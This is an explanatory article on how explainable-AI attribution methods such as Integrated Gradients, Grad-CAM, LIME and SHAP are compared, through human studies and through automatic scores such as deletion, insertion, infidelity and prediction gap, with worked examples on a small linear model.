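# How methods for explaining model predictions are compared: human studies, model-dependent metrics, distribution shift and distributional comparison

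## What explanation methods produce and why they are hard to grade

Explainable artificial intelligence is the part of machine learning that studies why a trained model gives the outputs it does. A large neural network has millions of adjustable numbers or more, and a person who read through them would learn almost nothing about why the network classified a particular loan application as a bad risk. Researchers have therefore devised explanation methods, which are procedures that take a model and an input and return an explanation of the output. Dozens of these methods exist, and they often give different explanations for the same prediction. There is no settled way to tell which explanation to believe.

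A popular form of explanation is the feature attribution, which gives each feature of an input a number for its contribution to one prediction. Features are the separate parts of the input, such as the columns of a medical record, the words of a sentence or the pixels of a photograph. The number is usually positive if the feature pushed the output up and negative if it pushed the output down. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution for a model F and an input x = (x1, …, xn) as a list (a1, …, an), where ai is the contribution of xi to F(x) relative to some comparison input.

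Measuring what a feature contributed usually means asking what would have happened without it, but a network that takes eight numbers as input cannot run on seven. The missing feature has to be replaced with something, such as zero or the average, or for images a patch of black, grey or blur. This replacement is the filler value (usually called the "baseline" in papers), and different methods and users choose different ones.

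For an image, the attribution has one number per pixel or region. These are too many to read as a list, so software displays them as a heatmap over the picture, called a saliency map. In a colour image, each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so it receives three numbers instead of one. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) averages the three, while other work takes the largest.

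### How the main families work

The oldest family of explanation methods for deep networks uses gradients. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image. The weights of that function are the gradient, which is the rate at which the score for a class changes as each pixel changes. One backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses, gives all the weights.

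Plain gradients miss a feature's contribution where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model with a single feature, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though only that feature could have raised the output. Their method, Integrated Gradients, follows a straight line from an input of filler values, such as a black image, to the real input. Each feature's attribution is its change in value times its average gradient along the line. In the example, starting from 0, that is 2 × ½ = 1, the whole change in output. The attributions always add up to the difference between the outputs at the real input and the starting point, a property called completeness.

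*SmoothGrad* addresses a different problem, the seemingly random speckle in gradient maps. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) add random noise to copies of the image, compute a map for each copy and average the maps. They saw little further change beyond 50 copies.

Class activation maps work at a coarser scale. A convolutional network, long the standard design for images, passes small filters over the picture, and each filter produces a grid, called a feature map, of how strongly it responds at each place. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method that computes the gradient of one class's score with respect to each feature map in the last convolutional layer. It averages each map's gradient over the grid to get one weight per map, adds up the weighted maps, and sets negative values to zero. For the networks of the time, this gave a grid of about 14 by 14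 cells. The method then enlarges this grid to cover the image. In a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog, the map for "tiger cat" covers the cat and the map for "boxer" covers the dog. An earlier method, CAM, could produce such maps only for networks with a particular final layer.

LIME and SHAP can explain a model by running it, without access to its internals. Both generate inputs near the real one, record the model's outputs and fit a simple linear model to them, called a surrogate, whose coefficients serve as the attribution. SHAP chooses and weights its generated inputs so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a joint payoff among players. Starting with every feature absent, features are added one at a time, and a feature's Shapley value is the change in output when it is added, averaged over all possible orders. SHAP usually estimates these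 values because the exact calculation needs an output for every subset of the features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the practical limit of the exact calculation at about 20 features, which have more than a million subsets.

### Four explanations of one diagnosis

In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to predict diabetes from the Pima Indians dataset, a standard collection of medical records. They took one person for whom the network predicted diabetes and ran four explanation methods on that prediction.

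| Method | Features that stand out |
|---|---|
| Plain gradients | Diabetes Pedigree Function (towards diabetes) |
| SHAP | Glucose (towards), body mass index (against) |
| LIME | Glucose and body mass index (towards), insulin (against) |
| Integrated Gradients | Glucose and body mass index (towards), blood pressure (against) |

The Diabetes Pedigree Function, a score for family history of diabetes, ranks highest under plain gradients but does not stand out under any other method. The disagreement over body mass index is worse because the methods conflict on direction. A doctor using LIME would tell a patient that their weight counted towards the prediction, while a doctor using SHAP would tell the same patient that it counted against it.

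Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this phenomenon in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. By disagreement they meant that the top features differed, came in a different order, or had opposite signs. They did not mean differences in the raw numbers, which all but one thought were not comparable, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are different quantities. In a follow-up survey of 24 data scientists, 86% of the responses on how to settle such conflicts were either arbitrary rules, such as sticking with a favourite method, or admissions of not knowing.

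Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two features, with the input (1, 3) and zero as the filler value. Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3). The first feature is always the smaller along this line, so only its growth changes the output, and it gets all the credit. Shapley values are calculated by adding the features one at a time and averaging over the two possible orders. Whichever feature is added first changes nothing, because the other is still zero, and whichever is added second raises the output to 1, so each gets half the credit on average. Sundararajan and colleagues, who were promoting Integrated Gradients, concede that preferring one answer "seems somewhat subjective".

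The choice of filler value can also change the explanation. Sarpong and Commey use the example of a model that multiplies two features, with the input (1, 1). Integrated Gradients splits the credit evenly between the features if it starts from (0, 0), but gives all of it to the second feature if it starts from (1, 0), because only that feature changes.

*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) argues that most of the disagreement among methods for neural networks comes from differences in what they measure, not from some methods being better than others. Plain gradients measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in a feature, whereas Integrated Gradients and SHAP divide the output itself among the features, so their rankings need not match. *GRANITE* (2026) takes a similar view, defining disagreement as a difference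 between explanations of the same kind of quantity that arises from how the methods mask absent features or count joint effects.

This convincingly explains where the disagreement comes from, but it is less helpful to the doctor, who still has four answers to the question of what the network relied on.

### Why there is no answer key

Explanation methods would be easy to grade if there were a ground truth, a known correct explanation for each prediction, to compare their outputs with. No ground truth exists for a real network. The network's owner can inspect every weight and repeat every step of the arithmetic, but still lacks a trustworthy summary of that arithmetic in terms of features, which is what an explanation method is meant to produce. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that people cannot judge whether an explanation is right about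 the model, because if they understood the model well enough to do so, they would not need the explanation.

An odd-looking attribution may reflect an error in the method or the actual behaviour of the model. Suppose a saliency map for a photograph of a ship highlights the water. The method may have attributed the prediction to the wrong pixels, or the network may really recognise ships by the water, and the map would look the same in both cases. Sundararajan and colleagues could find no empirical test that separated a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method, so they turned to axioms such as completeness. Smilkov and colleagues likewise acknowledge that the visual noise they set out to remove might accurately reflect how the network decides.

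Outlines that people draw around the object in each image are a poor answer key for explanations. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) points out that many models can detect the same object from different pixels, while scoring against a fixed outline favors the same map for all of them. The model's predictions don't provide an answer key either. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports 93,510 pairwise comparisons of models across 24 datasets and finds that models making the same predictions can still have different feature attributions, mainly because of their hypothesis class (the family of functions each model comes from, such as linear models or decision trees). Those attributions have no answer key, so the results can't show which were right, but they are strong evidence against the idea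 that one dataset and one set of predictions determine a single explanation.

Without a known correct explanation to compare against, it is easy to grade the wrong quality. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two qualities that earlier work often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model actually used, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person. An explanation can have either without the other. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's real reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

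Papers that introduce new methods have not always separated plausibility from faithfulness. Smilkov and colleagues, having no ground truth, inspected 200 images by eye and favoured maps that highlighted the object rather than the background. This tested plausibility, and a faithful method would have been rated poorly if the network relied on the background. The difficulty remains with newer models. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and have to use stand-ins that rest on different assumptions.

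Gevaert and colleagues distinguish a feature's importance to a particular model from its informativeness in the data, which does not depend on any model. If patient records give each height in both centimetres and inches, the two columns are equally informative. But a faithful attribution for a model that uses only the centimetres should assign no importance to the inches. An overfitted model can also rely on features that carry no real information. Someone studying diabetes may want to know which features are informative, while someone auditing a model needs to know which ones it used, so a method that serves one purpose well can mislead when used for the other.

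### A model small enough to check

Very simple models are the exception to all this, because their formula is the answer key. Take

f = 2·x1 + x2 + 0·x3

at the input (1, 1, 1), where the output is 3. For a linear model, Koenen and Wright hold, an ideal attribution should be proportional to each coefficient times the value of its feature. Here that gives 2, 1 and 0. Call this attribution A = (2, 1, 0). Plain gradients arrive at it, and so do Integrated Gradients and Shapley values if the filler value is zero.

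Attribution B = (0, 1, 2) gives the most credit to x3, which the model ignores, and none to x1, which matters most. Both A and B add up to 3, so B would pass a check for completeness alone. The formula makes it clear that A is correct and B is not, so the pair is useful for testing any procedure that has to choose between explanations without such a formula.

### The ways of comparing methods

Researchers compare explanation methods in several ways. They show explanations to people and ask for ratings or set a task that a good explanation should make easier. They also alter the input, for example by blanking out the pixels a method ranks highest, or scramble the model's weights, and measure how the output or the explanation changes. These scores are model-dependent metrics because computing them requires running the model. In Remove and Retrain (ROAR), researchers delete the highest-ranked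 features from the data, retrain the model and measure how much accuracy it loses.

Other comparisons need only the explanations, or the explanations and the model's recorded outputs. For example, the Wasserstein distance between two saliency maps is the least work needed to reshape one into the other, if each is treated as a pile of material spread over the image. *Axiomatic Explainer Globalness via Optimal Transport* (Hill, Bone and colleagues, 2024) applies this distance to all the explanations a method gives across a dataset, to measure how varied they are. AXE, which Rawal and colleagues propose in the paper with the diabetes example, scores an explanation by how well its top features recover the model's recorded predictions.

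## Asking people

The most direct way to compare explanation methods is to show their explanations to people. Human studies differ mainly in what the participants do, and the ranking of methods may change from one kind of study to another.

In the simplest studies, participants rate explanations or choose the one they like best, which measures plausibility and related reactions such as trust. In simulatability studies, they try to predict the model's output, since people who understand a model should be able to tell what it will do. Other studies show participants a prediction with its explanation and ask whether the prediction is correct, to test whether the explanation helps them catch the model's errors. The most realistic studies give participants a job, such as reviewing suspicious payments, and compare their decisions with and without explanations.

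For the small model f = 2·x1 + x2 + 0·x3, these measures can rank attributions A and B differently. Suppose the model's output is a diabetes risk score, x3 is the patient's blood glucose, and x1 is a code for the clinic that took the sample. Doctors would probably rate attribution B, which credits glucose, higher than attribution A, which correctly credits the clinic code. B would do badly in a simulatability study, because people who learned from it would expect higher glucose to raise the score, and it does not. But if the doctors had to diagnose the patients themselves, B might again do better than A, because it would remind them to look at the glucose.

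### Ratings

For the PASTA project, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues collected about 633,000 ratings of explanations for image classifiers (*Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, 2024). They used 1,000 images and 20 explanation methods, and five people rated each explanation on six questions. One question was whether the explanation matched how the rater would explain the class. Others covered trust, ease of understanding, and how much the explanation changed when the researchers altered the image. On five of the six questions, raters preferred saliency maps to explanations that list concepts.

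Kazmierczak and colleagues then trained a network to imitate the ratings, so that later researchers could score new explanations without recruiting raters. On the question about whether an explanation matched the rater's own, the network's scores had a correlation of about 0.50 with the most common human rating, compared with 0.84 for a single human rater. The network is therefore a rough substitute for human raters.

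None of the six questions tests whether an explanation is right about the model. This became a problem in one of the project's own experiments, where Kazmierczak and colleagues modified RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and gives weight to the parts whose presence keeps the class score high. They replaced some of that weight with the predicted human rating. When they optimised for ratings alone, the maps highlighted invented regions and left out real ones. Picking the best-rated method for each image did not reduce faithfulness on a standard score, but this is weak reassurance because the score was close to zero either way (0.063 against an average of 0.058, where 1 would be perfect).

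People may well be giving high ratings to saliency maps that contain no information about the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found that the output of some saliency methods depends on neither the model nor its training data. They compare these methods to edge detection, which traces the outlines in a picture without using a model. An outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for the label "bird", even if the network used other features to choose it.

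### Predicting the model

Simulatability studies partly avoid this problem, since a map unrelated to the model should not help anyone predict its output. The largest of them, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), recruited 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images along with the model's predictions, then guessed the model's output on seven new images. Some saw only the images and predictions while studying, and others also saw saliency maps from one of six methods.

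Participants saw no maps during the test, because a map can reveal the answer. *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023) describes a method that highlights the top half of the picture whenever the model detects a bird and the bottom half otherwise. Participants who saw such maps during the test would score perfectly without learning anything about how the model works.

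Colin and colleagues measure the usefulness of a method as a ratio:

Utility = (accuracy of guesses after studying with maps) ÷ (accuracy of guesses after studying without maps)

A value above 1 means the maps helped. This value was averaged over the rounds, and the experiment covered three tasks, with about 240 participants left in each after screening.

In the first task, the model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow, instead of the animal. By the third round, people who had studied without maps correctly predicted the model's output 62.9% of the time, compared with 84.1% for those who had studied Grad-CAM maps. Grad-CAM's utility over all the rounds was 1.34. A control group received maps of the parts of a picture that tend to catch the eye, computed without the model, and did slightly worse than the group with no maps.

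The second task used leaves from two plant families that a non-expert cannot tell apart by shape. Plain gradients, which had been among the least useful methods on the huskies, tied for first with SmoothGrad at 1.13. In the third task, the model often confused two species of fox, and no method helped. Colin and colleagues suggest that a saliency map shows which part of an image affected the prediction, but not what about that part mattered. For example, it can show that the ears mattered without showing whether the prediction depended on their being pointed or round. They estimated how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that the maps were less useful when the regions were more similar. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence comes from only three tasks.

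Other simulatability studies have been less encouraging. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that maps helped people notice some of the features a network responded to, but helped them very little in predicting its output on new images. Im and colleagues asked people with machine-learning experience whether a prediction would change after part of the image was blurred. They tested real explanation methods as well as "oracle" maps, which they drew by simple rules to reveal the right answer. Participants scored 56.9% without explanations and 68.1% with the oracle maps. The difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a real gain of that size. Participants interpreted the oracle maps in widely varying ways, so part of the problem may be that people find heatmaps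 hard to read even when the maps contain the right information.

### Catching the model's errors

An explanation would be very useful if it showed people when not to believe the model. Kim, Meister and colleagues tested this in *HIVE*, running 19 studies with 50 participants each. They compared Grad-CAM with three models designed to be interpretable: BagNet, which adds up evidence from small patches of the image, and ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which match parts of the image to stored examples.

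In the first task, participants saw one prediction and its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. Most of the images were hard for laypeople because they showed bird species. With Grad-CAM, participants believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. With the other three methods, they believed between 53.6% and 62.8% of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias. The studies had no group without explanations, so they cannot show how much of the belief came from the explanations and how much from a general habit of trusting computers.

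The second task was a better test. Participants saw four possible predictions for the same bird, each with a heatmap but no class name, and had to pick the correct one. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM, participants were right 71.2% of the time on images the model classified correctly and 26.4% on images it got wrong. Users most need heatmaps when the model is wrong, but in those cases the heatmaps were close to worthless, although they were informative when the model was right.

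Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, studied the accuracy of people and a model working together. They asked 320 lay participants whether a classifier's label for a photograph was right. Everyone saw the label and the model's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three training images of the predicted class that most resembled the photograph. The researchers deliberately used a difficult mixture of test images, including some they had altered to fool the model.

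| What participants saw besides the label | Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Confidence and map of the main object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Similar images did best on everyday photographs, but on dog breeds people did significantly worse when shown either similar images or maps from Extremal Perturbation, a method that searches for the pixels that best support a label. The results also depended on the mix of test images, and heatmaps looked better on everyday photographs when Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice. Teams with heatmaps then reached up to 88.8% accuracy, compared with 84.8% for teams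 with only confidence scores and 80.8% for the model alone.

The most informative row is the map of the main object, which came from a separate program that finds the most prominent thing in a picture and has no connection with the classifier. Participants did about as well with this map as with Grad-CAM. So even where heatmaps help, they may do so by directing people's eyes to the object, without giving any insight into the model. The review *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) concludes that other types of explanation usually outperform saliency maps, with exceptions that depend heavily on context.

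### Making better decisions

An explanation might also help people choose which model to use. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020), 796 participants compared two models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings in New York. One was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, so the New York model was more accurate. Participants saw bar charts of feature importance for each model and chose the model they expected to do better. One group saw bars with random values as a placebo.

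Participants who saw random bars as a placebo should have been right half the time, and with a basic set of features they were (49.5%). But when the researchers added eight more features, the figure rose to 60.2%. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people with nothing else to go on picked the model with the lower displayed error, which happened to be right in six of the ten examples. With the larger set, participants who saw SHAP explanations were right 69.5% of the time, nearly 20 percentage points better than guessing but only about nine better than the placebo. With the basic features, SHAP's advantage over the placebo was just three points. The weights of a simple linear model did better than SHAP with the basic features, at 55.1%, but fell to 46.7% with the larger set, below the placebo, so which explanation ranked higher depended on the feature set.

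*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to real work. It collected 3,735 case reviews on five datasets, covering card fraud, credit, income and maternal health. The reviewers saw the model's risk score, usually with a chart of the four features that had the largest Shapley values, and decided whether the case was a risk. They also reported how confident they were and whether the explanation was clear or confusing. Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, although the abstract mentions professional analysts.

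The study compared eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in the filler values they use for absent features. The table gives odds ratios for five of them. For confidence and accuracy, a ratio above 1 means better odds than with no explanation, while for clarity it means better odds than with the average explanation.

| Source of the filler values | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
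| Zero | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| The average | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| The data, one feature at a time | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Cases similar to this one | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| Cases with a chosen range of model outputs | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

No version produced a statistically significant change in accuracy, but several made reviewers significantly more confident. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without good reason. The accuracy estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate gain or loss, so the study does not prove that explanations are useless for this work. But a bank that surveyed its analysts would learn that the explanations had made them more confident in their decisions, and would have no evidence that the decisions had improved.

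*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) found the same gap between confidence and accuracy earlier. Fifty people used saliency maps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a model. They were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance, and reported high confidence about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

### Whether automatic scores can replace people

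Researchers would need fewer of these studies if a computer could predict the results. One approach compares explanations with regions that people have marked in advance. In the pointing game, a person has drawn a box around the object in each image. A saliency map scores a hit if its brightest point falls inside the box, and a method's score is its share of hits. A stricter measure, intersection over union, divides the area shared by the highlighted region and the box by the total area they cover.

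A faithful map of the husky model would highlight the snow and fail the pointing game. Both scores also predict human performance poorly. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well a Grad-CAM map located the object and how confident participants were in the prediction. Nguyen and colleagues compared the scores with the accuracy of their human-AI teams on images that the model had labelled correctly. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on everyday photographs, and negligible in the other cases, between −0.12 and 0.07.

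Scores that measure the model's response, such as deletion (blanking out the highest-ranked features) and insertion (putting them back), do no better. Colin and colleagues found only a weak, possibly negative, relation between deletion scores and how much a method helped people predict the model's behaviour. Among the Shapley variants that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested, the one that used zero as its filler value had the best deletion score but the lowest clarity rating. The variant with the best insertion score had the second-lowest clarity rating. When they analysed individual cases, none of the automatic scores was associated with greater clarity or confidence.

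*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compares ratings, a performance test and automatic scores as ways to evaluate saliency maps. Each of the 166 participants saw maps from LIME, Grad-CAM or Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that keeps only positive gradients and tends to highlight edges. The three groups did not differ in trust or satisfaction. Grad-CAM most improved people's ability to judge how well the classifier would perform, while Guided Backpropagation had the best automatic scores. Before collecting data, Kares and colleagues had predicted that people would prefer Guided Backpropagation and perform best with it, but neither happened. Some automatic scores correlated with people's understanding, but often in a counterintuitive direction, which makes them hard to use as substitutes for testing people.

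### Participants, cost and repeatability

One problem with human studies is the choice of participants. Most of the studies above used online workers, who may not resemble the doctors or engineers who would use the explanations. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their test with 11 machine-learning researchers, and similar images again beat Grad-CAM (76.7% against 68.0%), but with five or six people per group this is weak evidence. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), an earlier study of fraud detection, had only three professional analysts. Participants' culture may also matter. In *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman cite psychological evidence that people in Western and non-Western countries often explain things differently, and argue that research on explainable AI overlooks this.

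Studies with online workers can be inexpensive. One of the Grad-CAM studies by Kim and colleagues cost $70 for 50 participants, and Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one task at $50. Designing the study and building the interface take much more effort, and experts are harder to find and more expensive than online workers.

The more serious difficulty is that human studies are hard to repeat. Each new explanation method needs new participants, and small changes to the task can reverse the result, as they did with the Airbnb listings. *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 607 papers that contain user studies. It found that most of the studies lacked the information needed to repeat them, a comparison with a baseline, or placebo explanations, and that the participants and settings were not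 much like those in real use.

Most papers on explainable AI include no human study. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on the subject. They identified only 128 (0.7%) that had tested an explanation method with people. Thirteen of these did not report how many people took part, and many asked crude yes-or-no questions, such as whether the participant found the method explainable.

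The 0.7% figure is almost certainly too low. The search terms, applied to titles and abstracts, included phrases such as "human evaluation" and "user feedback" but not "user study", the usual name for this kind of work. The review by Pičulin and colleagues covers 607 papers, nearly five times as many as the search found. Suh and colleagues note that even a tenfold error would leave the share at 7%. They also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five had tested with users, so by any of these estimates most papers do not include human testing.

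### The case for human studies

Defenders of human studies accept most of these criticisms but argue that nothing can replace such studies. If an explanation is meant to help someone understand or use a model, the claim that a method works is a claim about people, and only testing with people can show whether it is true. Suh and colleagues compare an explanation to a signal, whose sender cannot know that it arrived without checking with the receiver. Properties such as brevity or plain language may make understanding more likely, but they do not guarantee it.

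Researchers adopted automatic scores as a cheap substitute for human studies, but in the comparisons above the scores did not identify the methods that helped people most, which strengthens this reply. Researchers can also remedy many of the flaws in human studies by measuring what participants do instead of what they say, hiding the explanations during the test, and including a placebo. Pičulin and colleagues therefore argue for better user studies and less reliance on automatic scores.

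This is convincing for usefulness, but it does not carry over to faithfulness. If a method fails to help people, its maps may be wrong about the model, or they may be right but hard to read, as the oracle maps of Im and colleagues seem to have been. A method that helps may still produce unfaithful maps, since people did as well with a map of the main object as with Grad-CAM. The weak correlations are ambiguous for the same reason. Deletion scores may measure faithfulness poorly, or they may measure it well while people's performance depends on something else. An auditor who needs to know whether a model used the clinic code has to test the model itself, because asking doctors which explanation helped them would not answer that question.

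## Altering the input or the model and measuring the response

If a model relies on a feature, changing that feature should change the model's output. An auditor who suspects that a diabetes model uses the clinic code can replace the code with a filler value, run the model again and measure how much the risk score changes. Researchers have used this check to score explanations automatically.

### Deletion and insertion

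*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced two of these scores, deletion and insertion, along with the RISE method. Unlike the pointing game, neither score depends on where people think the evidence in a picture lies.

To compute deletion, researchers rank the pixels by their attributions, black out the highest-ranked few, and record the probability that the model still gives to its original class. They repeat this until the whole image is black, plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and take the area under the curve. If h₀ is the output for the intact input and hₖ is the output after k of N steps, then

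Deletion = (1/N) × the sum of ½(hₖ₋₁ + hₖ) over k = 1, …, N

A low area is good because the probability falls quickly if the top-ranked pixels matter. Insertion instead starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a high area is good.

Petsiuk and colleagues used different filler values in the insertion and deletion tests. Restoring pixels to a plain canvas can create false evidence, since a classifier may label an oval patch on a plain background as a balloon. Blurring reduces this problem, so they used it for insertion. It does not work well for deletion, because a good classifier can often infer what is in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

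Both scores are averages over ImageNet photographs. The table gives the results for one network, ResNet50. The sliding-window method blanks out one square at a time and records the drop in probability.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 |

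RISE ranked first on both tests. But RISE works by hiding parts of the image, much as the deletion test does, so some of its lead may come from this similarity.

The shape of a map also affects the two scores. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion favours maps that sharply pick out a small region, because the probability then falls early. Insertion favours more spread-out maps, because they also restore useful secondary details. The paper prefers deletion because its early steps stay close to the real image, whereas insertion starts far from it.

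### The small model, step by step

The model f = 2·x1 + x2 + 0·x3 is simple enough to score by hand. The input is (1, 1, 1) and the filler value is 0. Attribution A = (2, 1, 0) gives the removal order x1, x2, x3, and attribution B = (0, 1, 2) gives the reverse.

| Features removed | Output under A | Output under B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| One | 1 | 3 |
| Two | 0 | 2 |
| Three | 0 | 0 |
| Area under the curve | 0.83 | 2.17 |

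The area for A is ⅓ × (2 + 0.5 + 0) = 0.83, and the area for B is ⅓ × (3 + 2.5 + 1) = 2.17. A lower area is better for deletion, so the metric correctly ranks A above B. Removing the features in a random order would give 1.5 on average, so B is worse than no explanation. For insertion, which starts from (0, 0, 0), the area is 2.17 for A and 0.83 for B. A higher area is better here, so A ranks above B again.

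The result depends on the filler value. Another problem with real networks is that a half-black photograph is unlike anything in their training data.

### Sizes as well as rankings

Deletion and insertion use an attribution only to decide the order in which to remove or add features. A third attribution, C = (5, 4, 3), gives the ignored feature x3 a score of 3, and its scores add up to 12 although the output is 3. But C ranks the features in the same order as A, so its deletion score is also 0.83.

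In *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) took a saliency map for a photograph of a bird and stretched its values by different amounts, without changing the ranking of the pixels by value. Some of the four resulting maps spread over much of the picture and others had a single bright spot, but all four had identical deletion and insertion scores.

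Whether this is a serious fault depends on how people use the explanation. A score based on rankings may be enough for the data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed, who cared more about the top features and their order than about raw numbers. But someone looking at a heatmap sees the sizes as brightness and will probably take a bright region to matter much more than a dim one.

To test the sizes of attributions, Gomez and colleagues proposed deletion correlation, the correlation between each region's attribution and the drop in the class score when that region is removed. Insertion correlation uses the rise in the score when a region is restored. For five standard methods on ResNet50, deletion correlation ranged from 0.32 to 0.57, while insertion correlation was between −0.12 and −0.04. So how brightly a map highlighted a region was almost unrelated to how much restoring that region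 raised the class score. Gomez and colleagues point out that the methods' designers had not aimed for such a correlation.

A related score, faithfulness correlation, removes one feature at a time and puts it back before removing the next. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, recommend it for finding the single feature that would change the output most. They contrast it with monotonicity, which adds features cumulatively in rank order and checks whether each one changes the output more than the next.

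Correlation also has a weakness, because adding the same constant to every score does not change it. Removing x1, x2 and x3 from the small model lowers the output by 2, 1 and 0. The scores in C are 5, 4 and 3, each 3 more than the corresponding drop, so they correlate perfectly with the drops.

### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a score that does catch C. They treat an attribution as a prediction of how much the output will fall when the input changes, and measure the squared error of the prediction:

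Infidelity = average of [I·Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

I lists the amount subtracted from each feature, and Φ is the attribution. The product I·Φ is the predicted fall: each feature's change times its score, summed over the features. The rest of the formula is the actual fall. The average runs over many random choices of I, and lower is better. Strictly, the scores in Φ must be per unit of change, but in the small model every removed feature goes from 1 to 0, so this makes no difference.

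Suppose researchers remove one feature at a time from the small model. A predicts every fall correctly, so its infidelity is 0. B predicts a fall of 0 for x1, where the true fall is 2, and a fall of 2 for x3, where the true fall is 0. Its squared errors are 4, 0 and 4, so its infidelity is their average, 2.67. C's predictions are all too high by 3, so its infidelity is 9.

| Attribution | Deletion | Infidelity, removing one feature at a time | Infidelity, removing all three at once |
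|---|---|---|---|
| A = (2, 1, 0) | 0.83 | 0 | 0 |
| B = (0, 1, 2) | 2.17 | 2.67 | 0 |
| C = (5, 4, 3) | 0.83 | 9 | 81 |

In the last column, researchers replace all the features together. B correctly predicts a fall of 3 and ties with A. Infidelity here tests for completeness, which B satisfies. The two columns use the same formula and differ only in the choice of I.

### The prediction gap

Tables of data often call for a simpler score. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, a benchmark for explanations of models that use such data, include two versions of the prediction gap:

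PGI = average of |f(x) − f(x′)|, where x′ is x with random noise added to its most important features

PGU = the same average, with the noise added to its unimportant features

Which features count as important depends on the explanation under test. A good explanation should have a high PGI and a low PGU. In the small model, moving x1 up or down by 0.1 changes the output by 0.2, while moving x3 changes nothing. If only the top feature counts as important and only the bottom one as unimportant, A has a PGI of 0.2 and a PGU of 0, while B has a PGI of 0 and a PGU of 0.2. C has the same values as A because the prediction gap does not depend on the sizes of the scores.

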